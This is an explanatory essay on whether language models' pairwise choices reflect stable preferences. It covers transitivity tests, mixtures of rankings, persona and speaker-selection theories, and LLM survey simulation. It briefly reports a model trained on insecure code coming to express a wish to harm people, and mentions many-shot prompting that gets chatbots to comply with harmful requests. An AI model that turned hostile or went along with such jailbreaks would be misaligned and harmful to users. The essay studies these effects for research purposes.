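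A single ranking with noise can't produce this result if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. If A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's at least as high as C's, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps. A larger gap means a higher rate of choice. This gives a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

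In the voting cycle, A would have to beat C at least two thirds of the time but does so only one third of the time. This also violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

The voting cycle does satisfy another condition, which every distribution over rankings must meet:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To see why, take a single ranking and count each statement as 1 if it is true of that ranking and 0 if it is false. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, the first two terms add up to at most 1. The total is therefore at most 1 for every ranking, and so is the average over all of them, which is the triangle condition.

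For the voting cycle, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. No distribution over rankings can produce a stronger cycle. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total would be 1.4, and no distribution over rankings could produce those choices, however many rankings it included.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* explains that the triangle condition is a complete test for choices between pairs when there are at most five options. With more options, the choices must also meet further conditions, and it appears that no manageable list of these is possible. Choices between pairs from a set of 50 options can therefore satisfy the triangle condition for every three options and still not fit any distribution over rankings.

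### Chocolate, fruit snacks and laptops

Pooled data from people often violate strong stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%.

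A mixture of people who each have a fixed ranking can explain all three figures. Suppose 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last, and another 3% rank KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's last. The other 39% rank fruit snacks first, with 23% ranking KitKat above M&M's and 16% ranking M&M's above KitKat. Then 84% prefer KitKat to M&M's, 58% prefer M&M's to fruit snacks, and 61% prefer KitKat to fruit snacks, even though each person chooses consistently.

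Some pairs may also be harder to compare than others. Choosing between two laptops is easy if they differ only in colour, but much harder if they also differ in brand, speed and storage. A buyer might therefore choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but several rankings can't explain it, because the triangle total is 1.2. Several rankings can explain the voting cycle, but one ranking with hard comparisons can't.

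Si tested both explanations on two existing experiments, one about snacks and one about how similar images look. In both, differences between people explained the data better than hard comparisons did. Researchers who find the same violations of strong stochastic transitivity in a language model also have to separate these two explanations, and they can't do it by counting the violations.

### Jokes, dilemmas, cities and isotopes

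Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for these violations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four sets of 50 items. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment in which people answered such questions.

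Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a set. The researchers used four prompts, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. They presented each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters instead of "A" and "B".

To measure violations, they first ranked the items by their average win rate against the other 49. For every three items in that order, they calculated

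shortfall = max(max[P(A over B), P(B over C)] − P(A over C), 0)

and averaged the shortfalls. For example, if a model chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, the shortfall is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

Sampling error would produce some shortfall even with a single ranking. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice rate. They assumed nothing about its shape except that a larger gap never lowers the rate. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and calculated the average shortfall in each.

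The models' shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. Pooling the prompts could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test within each combination of prompt and order. An excess remained in all 27 combinations of model and task that they list, and its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. In one cycle of choices, OpenAI's GPT-OSS sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

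### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations with a mixture of rankings. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores. They then allow up to five separate sets of scores, called components. In component k, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P_k(i over j) = α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × 1 / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik))

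where θ_ik is the score of item i and α_k is the chance that the model just tosses a coin. The overall probability is

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k P_k(i over j)

where π_k is the weight of component k. To summarise the weights, the researchers use an effective number of components:

exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k)

The effective number of components equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Fitting people's answers to the moral dilemmas gave components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of about 2.6. The largest component corresponds to sparing children and pregnant women. The second corresponds to sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law, at the expense of children and pregnant women.

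| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

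(An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers flagged as unreliable.)

On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). The older and smaller Gemma 3 has about two, and neither resembles either of the two main human components. This fits the finding in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models are more coherent. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and Gemma 4 has about three components for jokes.

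A mixture of five components has about 250 adjustable numbers, compared with 49 for a single Bradley–Terry ranking, so it would fit the data better whether or not the language model had several rankings. Chawla and colleagues therefore held out all the answers for one fifth of the pairs, fitted both the mixture and the single ranking to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture predicted the held-out answers at least as well as the single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

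This is the paper's best evidence for several rankings. A set of scores can help predict a model's answers about other pairs, because each item appears in 49 pairs. A model may also have an odd habit that affects one pair, but that wouldn't help predict its answers about another.

The gains in prediction don't follow the component counts very closely, though. They were small or absent for jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to fits with nearly one component, but five of the seven models have well over one component for jokes, and four have more than two for cities, including OLMo 3 with 4.86.

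### Other ways to get the same violations

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model with a single ordering can explain the choices. They use "random utility" only for models in which every item's noise is an independent draw from the same distribution. In Block and Marschak's more general sense, their mixture is itself a random utility model, because every component amounts to a distribution over rankings (a coin toss is the same as drawing from all possible rankings with equal probability). Their results count against a single ranking with one kind of noise, but not against random utility in this general sense.

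Chawla and colleagues list the Thurstonian model among those that must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this is true only if every outcome has the same variance. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it need not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

For example, let A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0.9, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The model chooses A over B almost 100% of the time, B over C 50% of the time and A over C 54% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be almost 100%, even though the means have only one ranking. The utility of C varies so much here that the model may hardly seem to rank it, but less extreme numbers have a similar effect. With means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the rates are 76%,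 62% and 74%, so the last rate is about two percentage points too low. Many of the excess shortfalls in the experiment average between one and four points.

Even with unequal variances, a Thurstonian model can't produce a majority cycle. GPT-OSS's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman would be evidence against such a model if these cycles are more common than sampling error would produce. The paper tabulates the size of the shortfalls but not the frequency of majority cycles. It also doesn't test whether the mixture predicts better than a Thurstonian model with unequal variances. That comparison would be fairer, since the unequal variances add only about one number per item.

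The letters may have caused some of the violations too. According to the published procedure, the researchers drew two letters for each pair of items, and each item kept its letter in every prompt and in both orders. Suppose a model has no preference among jokes X, Y and Z but tends to pick whichever letter comes earlier in the alphabet. If the letters are D for X and T for Y in the first pair, F for Y and R for Z in the second, and B for Z and M for X in the third, the model will tend to pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, regardless of the order in which the jokes appear. Repeating the test within one prompt and one order doesn't remove this effect, and the researchers ran no separate check for labels. However, a tendency to pick certain letters can't easily explain the gains on held-out pairs, since those pairs had their own random letters.

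A mixture can't explain all the violations either. In eight of the 27 combinations of model and task, the fit has an effective component count of 1.00. A single Bradley–Terry component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with coin tosses, so these eight should show no excess shortfall if the mixture is the whole explanation. All eight show an excess shortfall, and its typical size ranges from 1.1 percentage points for Gemma 4 on cities to 7.7 for OLMo 3 on half-lives. Across all 27 combinations, the correlation between the component count and the excess shortfall is only about 0.3. Letter habits, hard comparisons and unequal variances are possible causes of the remaining violations.

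The triangle condition would be a useful check because a mixture of rankings has to satisfy it, while hard comparisons can violate it. Chawla and colleagues don't report it. If many triples exceeded 1 by more than sampling error allows, a mixture of rankings would not be enough to explain the data. If nearly all stayed below 1, the result would give the mixture some support.

### What counts as a component?

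Chawla and colleagues checked for violations within each prompt, but they fitted the mixture to the answers from all the prompts together. Half of the prompts gave the model a role. If the model used one ranking per prompt, but a different one for each, the pooled answers would still look like a mixture. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser like this, with a separate ranking for each frame. Fitting the mixture to each prompt separately would show whether the components are present in all of them, and whether their weights shift with the prompt.

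The highest counts are also hard to interpret, because the fit allowed at most five components. DeepSeek-R1's count on the moral dilemmas was 4.89, close to that limit, so the model may have five rankings, a dozen, or no stable set. The uncertainty interval is very narrow, from 4.86 to 4.91, but it was calculated under the same five-component limit.

The researchers tested their method on simulated data with known answers. In their detailed examples, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 1.00 with one component and 0.95 with five, and most of the error was in the components with the least weight. The method also underestimated the amount of coin tossing when there were five components. The paper describes recovery as good for up to four components, but the simulations it lists used one, two, three and five.

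A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values, and this is clearest with factual questions. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States by population. Two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third out of the 50 cities, close to New York. The component with the most weight ranks it 41st. DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to have poor information about Denver, and so to guess differently on different occasions, than to have two value systems that disagree about the city's population.

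Chawla and colleagues recognise this, and call the extra components for factual questions "structured confusion". For moral dilemmas and jokes, they interpret the components as different value systems. But the fitting method is the same for all four tasks, and the scores alone don't show whether they come from a moral outlook or from confusion. One of Gemma 3's components on the moral dilemmas spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The researchers say this component is hard to interpret cleanly, and it may also come from confusion.

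Researchers would need evidence other than the choices to support the claim about values. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for common topics in that reasoning. If the answers that favor high-status people usually follow arguments about status, and the answers that favor children usually follow arguments about vulnerability, speaking of two outlooks would be reasonable. If the arguments are much the same in both cases, the components are probably just a convenient summary of inconsistent answers.

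### Why did the portfolio choices look transitive?

In the portfolio experiment, Buchanan and Foster reported transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1.000. This seems to conflict with the results of Chawla and colleagues, who found intransitivity almost everywhere. Gemma 4 (31B), which was tested in both experiments, scored 0.968 on the portfolios but had an excess shortfall in all four tasks in the other experiment.

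The two experiments used "transitive" in different senses. Buchanan and Foster tested for weak stochastic transitivity. If the model favored A over B and B over C, it only had to favor A over C by any margin to pass. The snack choices would pass this test because 61% is more than half, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity by 23 percentage points.

An example from Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, shows how much room there is between the two conditions. It adds a cycle of strength β to a ranking in which A, B and C are one unit apart. The strengths of preference are then

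- A over B: 1 + β
- B over C: 1 + β
- A over C: 2 − β

Strong transitivity holds if β is less than 1/2, and weak transitivity holds if β is less than 2. A model with a β of 1 would therefore get a perfect score on Buchanan and Foster's measure but would add to the shortfall that Chawla and colleagues measured.

The options were also different. Two portfolios differ only in expected return and risk, and a formula with two adjustable numbers accounts for most of the choices between them. Two pedestrians may differ in age, sex, profession and whether they crossed on a red light, so different considerations can more easily decide different pairs. The results for cities fit this explanation. Cities differ in a single quantity, and for all seven models the typical excess shortfall was smaller for cities than for moral dilemmas.

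Strong stochastic transitivity is also easy to violate when two options are nearly tied. If a model barely favors B over C, it should choose A over C at almost the same rate as A over B, so even a slight quirk in how it answers one of the pairs can break the condition. With 50 items there are 19,600 triples, and many are likely to contain a close pair.

A dispute about human choices shows the risk of using the stricter condition. Suppose someone chooses between a sure payment and a lottery, and then between two new lotteries that offer the same prizes at a quarter of the original chances. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both cases. If her log-odds of taking the sure payment are 2, she takes it 88% of the time. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so with the same amount of independent noise, her log-odds fall to 0.5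 and she picks the corresponding option 62% of the time. An experimenter who expected equal rates would wrongly conclude that she violates the theory. If she instead drew a new expected utility function for each choice, the two rates would be equal.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend testing only whether the majority choice switches, and they prove that this test gives no false alarms under the noise models they consider. They applied it to 143 earlier experiments on this effect and detected the usual violation of the theory in 41%, whereas a survey that used a looser standard had counted 78%.

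By the same reasoning, a clear majority cycle is stronger evidence against a single ranking than a shortfall in strong stochastic transitivity, because it also rules out a ranking with unequal variances. Buchanan and Foster found few such cycles, which supports the preference interpretation for portfolios but doesn't show that the models have only one ranking. Suppose a model follows one ranking 60% of the time and its exact reverse 40% of the time. In every pair, it would choose the option that the first ranking places higher 60% of the time. It would have a perfect transitivity score and no shortfall in strong stochastic transitivity, and its utilities would correctly predict every majority choice, even though 40% of its answers came from the reverse ranking.

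A model's decisiveness gives some idea of how much its rankings could differ. In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 90.3% of its answers to the favored outcome on average. If those answers came from several rankings, the rankings that produce about nine tenths of the answers would have to agree on an average pair. They could still disagree about close pairs, but together they would be close to the single ranking that the preference interpretation assumes. DeepSeek-R1's answers to the moral dilemmas are much harder to describe with a single ranking. If its five components are real and have roughly equal weights, a user who asks once gets an answer from one of them, and the ranking researchers compute from the average may not match any of the five.

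## Does the prompt select whose answers the model gives?

If a model's answers come from several rankings, one explanation is that many people who want different things wrote its training text. Working out what sort of person is writing a document makes it easier to predict how the document continues. On this view, a language model reproduces the answers of simulated speakers, meaning characters or types of author, and different prompts bring out different rankings because each prompt is evidence about which speaker comes next.

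### A sum over speakers

In symbols, the view is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_s P(s | prompt) × P(answer | s, prompt)

where s is a speaker, P(s | prompt) is the weight that the prompt gives to that speaker, and the last term is how often that speaker would give the answer. The weights come from Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(s | prompt) ∝ P(s) × P(prompt | s)

Pre-training gives us a reason to expect something like this. Suppose each training document was written by a speaker drawn at random. The best possible forecast of the next word is then exactly this sum, so a model that predicts well should come close to it, even if nothing inside the model resembles a list of speakers.

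For example, an experimenter offers a safe option and a risky one, and the prompt leaves two possible speakers. A cautious speaker has a weight of 0.7 and picks the safe option 90% of the time, and a bold speaker has a weight of 0.3 and picks it 20% of the time. The model picks the safe option with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The experimenter then adds a remark about skydiving that a bold speaker is six times as likely to make as a cautious one. The odds that the speaker is cautious fall from 7:3 to 7:18, a weight of 0.28, and the probability of the safe option falls to about 0.40. The majority answer reverses, although the options and the two speakers are the same as before.

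For a single prompt, the formula can fit any response distribution, as softmax can, for instance with one speaker who always answers "A" and another who always answers "B". It becomes testable when the same few speakers must explain the answers to many questions. Suppose the cautious speaker would buy travel insurance 80% of the time and the bold one 40%. If the skydiving remark only changes who is speaking, it should also lower the model's rate of buying insurance from 68% to 51%. A different result would be evidence against this pair of speakers, and against the whole approach if other sets of speakers also repeatedly failed.

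### Role play and twenty questions

By 2022, writers on online forums were describing language models as simulators. They compared the trained model to the laws of physics and its characters to the objects that obey those laws. On this view, the model can produce a character who wants something without wanting it itself.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea for chatbots and describes them in two ways. In the simpler description, a chatbot plays a single character, which the developer introduces in the text placed before the conversation. In the other, it keeps a distribution over all the characters who fit the conversation so far, updating it as the conversation goes on and never settling on one character. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, where performers make up their parts as they go.

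Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes/no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them equally well. Someone who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

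This argument has no measured data behind it, but it agrees with how sampling works. The program recomputes its probabilities from the text, so a random choice of object leaves no trace unless the model writes it down. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could write it in a hidden monologue. Without such notes, the same applies to speakers. When the answers in a conversation seem to come from one person, this is because the earlier answers are in the text and the later ones fit them.

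Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the underlying model has no preferences of its own, not even simulated ones, and that there is no true voice behind the characters. But they were writing mainly about models that had only been pre-trained, and nearly all the experiments on model choices use models that developers have also trained to be assistants.

### Two safe choices in a row

The two-speaker example gives a test of whether a speaker lasts through a conversation. If the model drew a new speaker for every answer, with the same weights each time, the probability of two safe choices in a row would be 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.48. If one speaker gives both answers, it is

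0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.58

With 400 two-question conversations, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these figures.

This test requires both questions to be in the same conversation. Samples from separate conversations are independent whatever produces them, so the probability of two safe choices will be 0.48 even if each conversation has a single speaker. Most experiments on model choices ask every question in a new conversation, which is sensible for other reasons but makes this test impossible.

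The test works because the first answer is evidence about the speaker. A safe first answer raises the cautious speaker's weight from 0.70 to 0.91, so the next answer is safe 84% of the time. After a risky first answer, the next answer is safe 36% of the time. To measure these two rates, an experimenter can write each first answer into the conversation herself instead of waiting for the model to produce it, because the same text gives the same probabilities for the next answer.

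If the model tended to repeat itself, that would also push the figure above 0.48. Changing which letter stands for the safe option guards against the model repeating letters, and a longer conversation helps test whether it is repeating choices. If there are just these two speakers, the probability of a safe answer rises from 84% after one safe answer to 89% after two, because the evidence for the cautious speaker has grown, and no run of safe answers can push it above 90%. If the model only copied its latest answer, the probability would stay at 84%.

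Even if a model passed the test, its choices could still reveal preferences. Each speaker could have a firm ranking, so the model would have several sets of preferences, only one of which would apply in any given conversation. In the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted, by contrast, the model draws a new ranking for every question.

### A chat about jokes and a file in C++

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) think that "character" is too narrow a term for what a prompt selects. A log file comes from an automatic process, and a body of code may come from thousands of people, but either one still affects what text is likely to come next. Kovač and colleagues call any such context a perspective, and argue that using a language model always induces one.

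They tested a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from March 2023 on two psychological questionnaires, one covering ten personal values, such as power and benevolence, and the other covering six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. They changed the context in three ways that seem to have nothing to do with values:

- GPT-4 played a human user and chatted with the model about chess, history, a poem, grammar or jokes, and the question then arrived as the user's last message.
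- The question appeared as part of a chat, a configuration file, Python code, C++ code or a LaTeX document.
- The question followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

The researchers asked each question separately, with 50 random orderings of the possible answers, and took the model's top-scoring answer each time. The topic of the chat and the format of the text significantly changed all 16 scores, and the music paragraphs changed 13. The model scored higher on indulgence after a chat about jokes than after one about grammar. It scored lower on benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the text was in C++ than when it was a chat.

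The result for jokes makes sense if the prompt is evidence about the speaker, since someone who has been telling jokes is probably more easygoing than someone correcting grammar. It is less clear why C++ would suggest a less benevolent speaker. An unfamiliar format might make the answers more erratic, which would pull high scores towards the middle of the scale and look like a change in values. If this is the reason, values the model normally rates low should score higher in C++.

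Kovač and colleagues describe the shifts as hard to predict. They take this as evidence against treating a model as an individual, but it's also a problem for the view that the prompt selects whose answers the model gives. That view explains the shifts only after the fact, unless someone can say in advance who writes in C++ and what those people value.

Statistical significance is also easy to reach here, because the 50 runs in each context differ only in the order of the answers, so even a small but steady shift would be significant. The researchers do report that the changes were often much bigger than those in people over eight years of early adulthood. But this result comes from one old model, and benevolence and universalism hardly changed with context in the larger study by Zhang and colleagues.

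In a second experiment, Kovač and colleagues told 16 models which values to express. They scored each model by how far the requested values rose above the others on a scale from 0 to 1. On personal values, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 0.68 and GPT-4 0.52, while the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had not been trained as an assistant, reached at most 0.09. So training as an assistant doesn't seem to tie a model to one set of values, and may make it better at adopting others on request. (LLaMA may also just have been bad at filling in questionnaires.)

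### How steady is the assistant?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that users of a chatbot mostly interact with one character, which they call the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs, goals and preferences to this character, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the program that produces it.

In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* treats post-training as further evidence about the speaker. After pre-training, the language model has a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of an AI assistant. Each post-training example raises the weight of the versions under which the Assistant's answer was likely and lowers the weight of the others.

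This could explain some odd experimental results that Marks and colleagues describe. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, this didn't happen. Suppose that a malicious assistant would slip insecure code into half of its replies to ordinary requests, and a helpful one into 1% of them. Each such reply multiplies the odds of malice by 50. But if the user asks for insecure code, and both kinds of assistant would supply it 90% of the time, the odds stay where they were. (The percentages are invented, but the logic is that of the persona selection model.)

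According to *the persona selection model*, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation changes it further. The paper explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is one stable speaker. Still, Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant's traits to predict most of a chatbot's behavior, which would be unlikely if the distribution were very wide. Kovač and colleagues, who also tested a post-trained model, reject altogether the idea that a model is a single individual.

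This disagreement is partly about how much weight post-training gives to one speaker. In the example with two speakers, a single remark about skydiving reduced the cautious speaker's weight from 0.7 to 0.28. If post-training had raised that weight to 0.999, the same remark would reduce it only to 0.994, and the model would seem to have one stable speaker. Four independent remarks, each six times as likely from the bold speaker as from the cautious one, would reduce it from 0.999 to 0.44. Users can get some chatbots to answer harmful requests by filling the prompt with many examples of an assistant doing so. Marks and colleagues explain that these examples give the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

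The preference interpretation is strongest when one speaker has nearly all the weight in ordinary use. That speaker's ranking will then predict nearly all the answers, and it is reasonable shorthand to call it the model's own. Whether a simulated speaker really wants anything is a separate problem. If a prompt reverses the ranking, a researcher can say that the prompt switched to a different speaker, so the new answers aren't evidence against the original ranking. But she needs a way to identify the switch other than the reversal itself, or no result could count against the ranking.

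### Does a model update by Bayes' rule?

In the insecure code example, the answers move in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts. It is harder to show that they move by the right amount, but researchers can check some of the rule's consequences without knowing who the speakers are.

If the prompt selects whose answers the model gives, the order of the evidence about the speaker should not matter, as long as the remarks are independent once we know the speaker. Each remark then multiplies the odds that the speaker is one kind of person rather than another by its own factor, and multiplication gives the same result in either order. Mentioning skydiving and then a savings account should therefore have the same effect as mentioning the savings account first. A test needs remarks that don't refer to each other, both placed well before the question so that neither is the last thing in the prompt.

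Another consequence is that updating can't change the average. In the two-speaker example, the first answer is safe 69% of the time, and the next one is then safe 84% of the time. The first answer is risky 31% of the time, and the next is then safe 36% of the time. The overall rate for the second answer is

0.69 × 0.84 + 0.31 × 0.36 = 0.69

which is the same as for the first. If the model's second answers to an equivalent question are safe 80% of the time, it is doing more than revising its estimate of a fixed speaker. The experimenter has to sample at a temperature of 1 for this check, because other settings distort the probabilities.

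There is less reason to expect a model to pass after post-training. Reward training has the form of Bayes' rule only in the ideal case that Korbak and colleagues analysed. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of their theory in which a post-trained model still only predicts text, using revised probabilities for who is writing. They say this version "seems somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence".

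Some of that evidence comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message from a user who wants Claude to do one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

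The researchers made 50 versions of this message from five tasks that Claude likes and five that it dislikes, and varied which task went with heads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally gave a much higher probability to the outcome it would prefer, while the same model before post-training usually stayed near 50%. The model is predicting the user's words here, and an ordinary user's coin flip doesn't depend on Claude's preferences, so a model that had only updated its beliefs about the Assistant would have no reason to change its forecast of the coin.

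This is evidence for the preference interpretation, because the Assistant's ranking of tasks influences text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. But there are other explanations. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers, or that the model has learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. In the example they print, the disliked task is also dangerous, so a general tendency to steer text away from harm would have the same effect. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks that Claude ranks far apart would help show whether the effect comes from the ranking or from an aversion to dangerous text.

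### Standing in for Americans

If a model reproduces the speakers it learned from, economists might use its answers to study those people. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking respondents which of two lives they would prefer. They wrote 28 short life stories, each covering someone's work, family, hobbies and death, and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Their main analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to match the adult population.

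OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices, once with an immediate one-letter answer and once after reasoning. The prompt read, "You are an adult American, over 18 years old." The researchers collected its answers before anyone had published the human results, so those results can't have been in its training text.

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
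| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Value of a longer life, relative to people | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Weight of hardship at work, relative to people | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

(The last two rows follow from the published estimates. Each divides the response to one feature of a life by the response to income, and sets the human figure to 1.)

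GPT-5.4 therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. A model can do this by predicting what most people choose. If 71% of people choose the more popular life in each pair, two strangers agree only 59% of the time, but someone who always names the more popular life is right 71% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues use a statistical model of noise and differences in taste to estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be anywhere from about two thirds to 100%.

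The agreement also extends to how much people value different things. The researchers calculated what each of the 28 stories was worth in income, apart from the details they had varied. The values from GPT-5.4's immediate answers rose one for one with the human values and accounted for 84% of the variation in them. After reasoning, GPT-5.4 predicted choices slightly better, but its values accounted for only 58% of the variation, and its value for a long life was more than twice the human value.

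These results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 has learned what Americans typically prefer, but it does not reproduce the variety of their preferences. If it answered each time as a randomly chosen American would, two of its answers to the same question would agree 61% of the time, as often as two Americans do. Its immediate answers agree 92% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life. A pollster who sampled GPT-5.4 a thousand times and reported the percentages as public opinion would miss most of this minority.

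More information about the respondent should improve the model's predictions if it makes the model give more weight to similar speakers. The researchers tried adding each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another run, they also added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money and risk. Neither meaningfully improved the predictions. GPT-5.4 may not have learned how these characteristics relate to the lives that people want, or the relationship may be too weak to help anyone predict them.

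The order of the stories also affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. This looks more like a bias of the model itself than of a simulated American. The researchers could correct for it because they had varied the order. Surveys that use a single layout don't allow this correction, and Khan and colleagues showed how much layout can affect answers. GPT-4.1 and o3 gave broadly similar results to GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini matched people less well.

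Because the prompt assigned a role, the study doesn't show which lives GPT-5.4 would choose without one. A researcher could find out by asking about the same pairs without the sentence about being an adult American. If the choices stayed the same, the model's default speaker might share the preferences of a typical American, or the sentence might have had no effect. Telling the model that it is an adult from another country, where a survey has found different preferences, would help distinguish these explanations.

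## Do a model's choices predict what it does in other tasks?

Almost every experiment so far has asked a model to pick one of several options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will pick tea from a menu, and she will usually also pay more for it, rate it higher and walk further to get it. Economists use the term "procedure invariance" for the requirement that choosing, pricing, rating and acting all imply the same ranking.

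Procedure invariance means that a model ranks outcomes the same way whichever method is used to measure its preferences. Testing for it separates the two interpretations more sharply than rewording a question does. If a ranking of outcomes produces a model's choices, the same ranking should appear in the prices it puts on those outcomes and in its work on tasks that affect them. If the choices reflect only a distribution of responses to a prompt, a question about price is a different prompt, and the answers need not match the choices. They may still match, because the same training shaped both.

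People's choices often don't match the preferences they show in other tasks. Suppose that one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another a 25% chance of $32, so that both pay $8 on average. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic drew attention to the fact that, with pairs like this, people tend to choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the riskier one. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), Amos Tversky and colleagues proposed in 1990 that this reversal happens because people give payoffs more weight when they set a price than when they choose.

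Like the stamp collector, they are vulnerable to a money pump. If a woman buys and sells at the prices she names, a dealer can sell her the riskier gamble for $9, swap it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buy that back for $7, leaving her $2 poorer with neither gamble. As with framing effects, this kind of failure limits what an experimenter can infer about prices or effort from a model's choices alone, but it doesn't show that the model has no preferences.

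### A safe choice and a high price

A preregistered experiment in 2026 repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each made up of a safer gamble and a riskier one with a larger payoff. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles, gave a selling price for the safer one, and gave a selling price for the riskier one. Each model did each task ten times per pair under every combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings. Including eight extra pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, the experiment took 25,920 calls.

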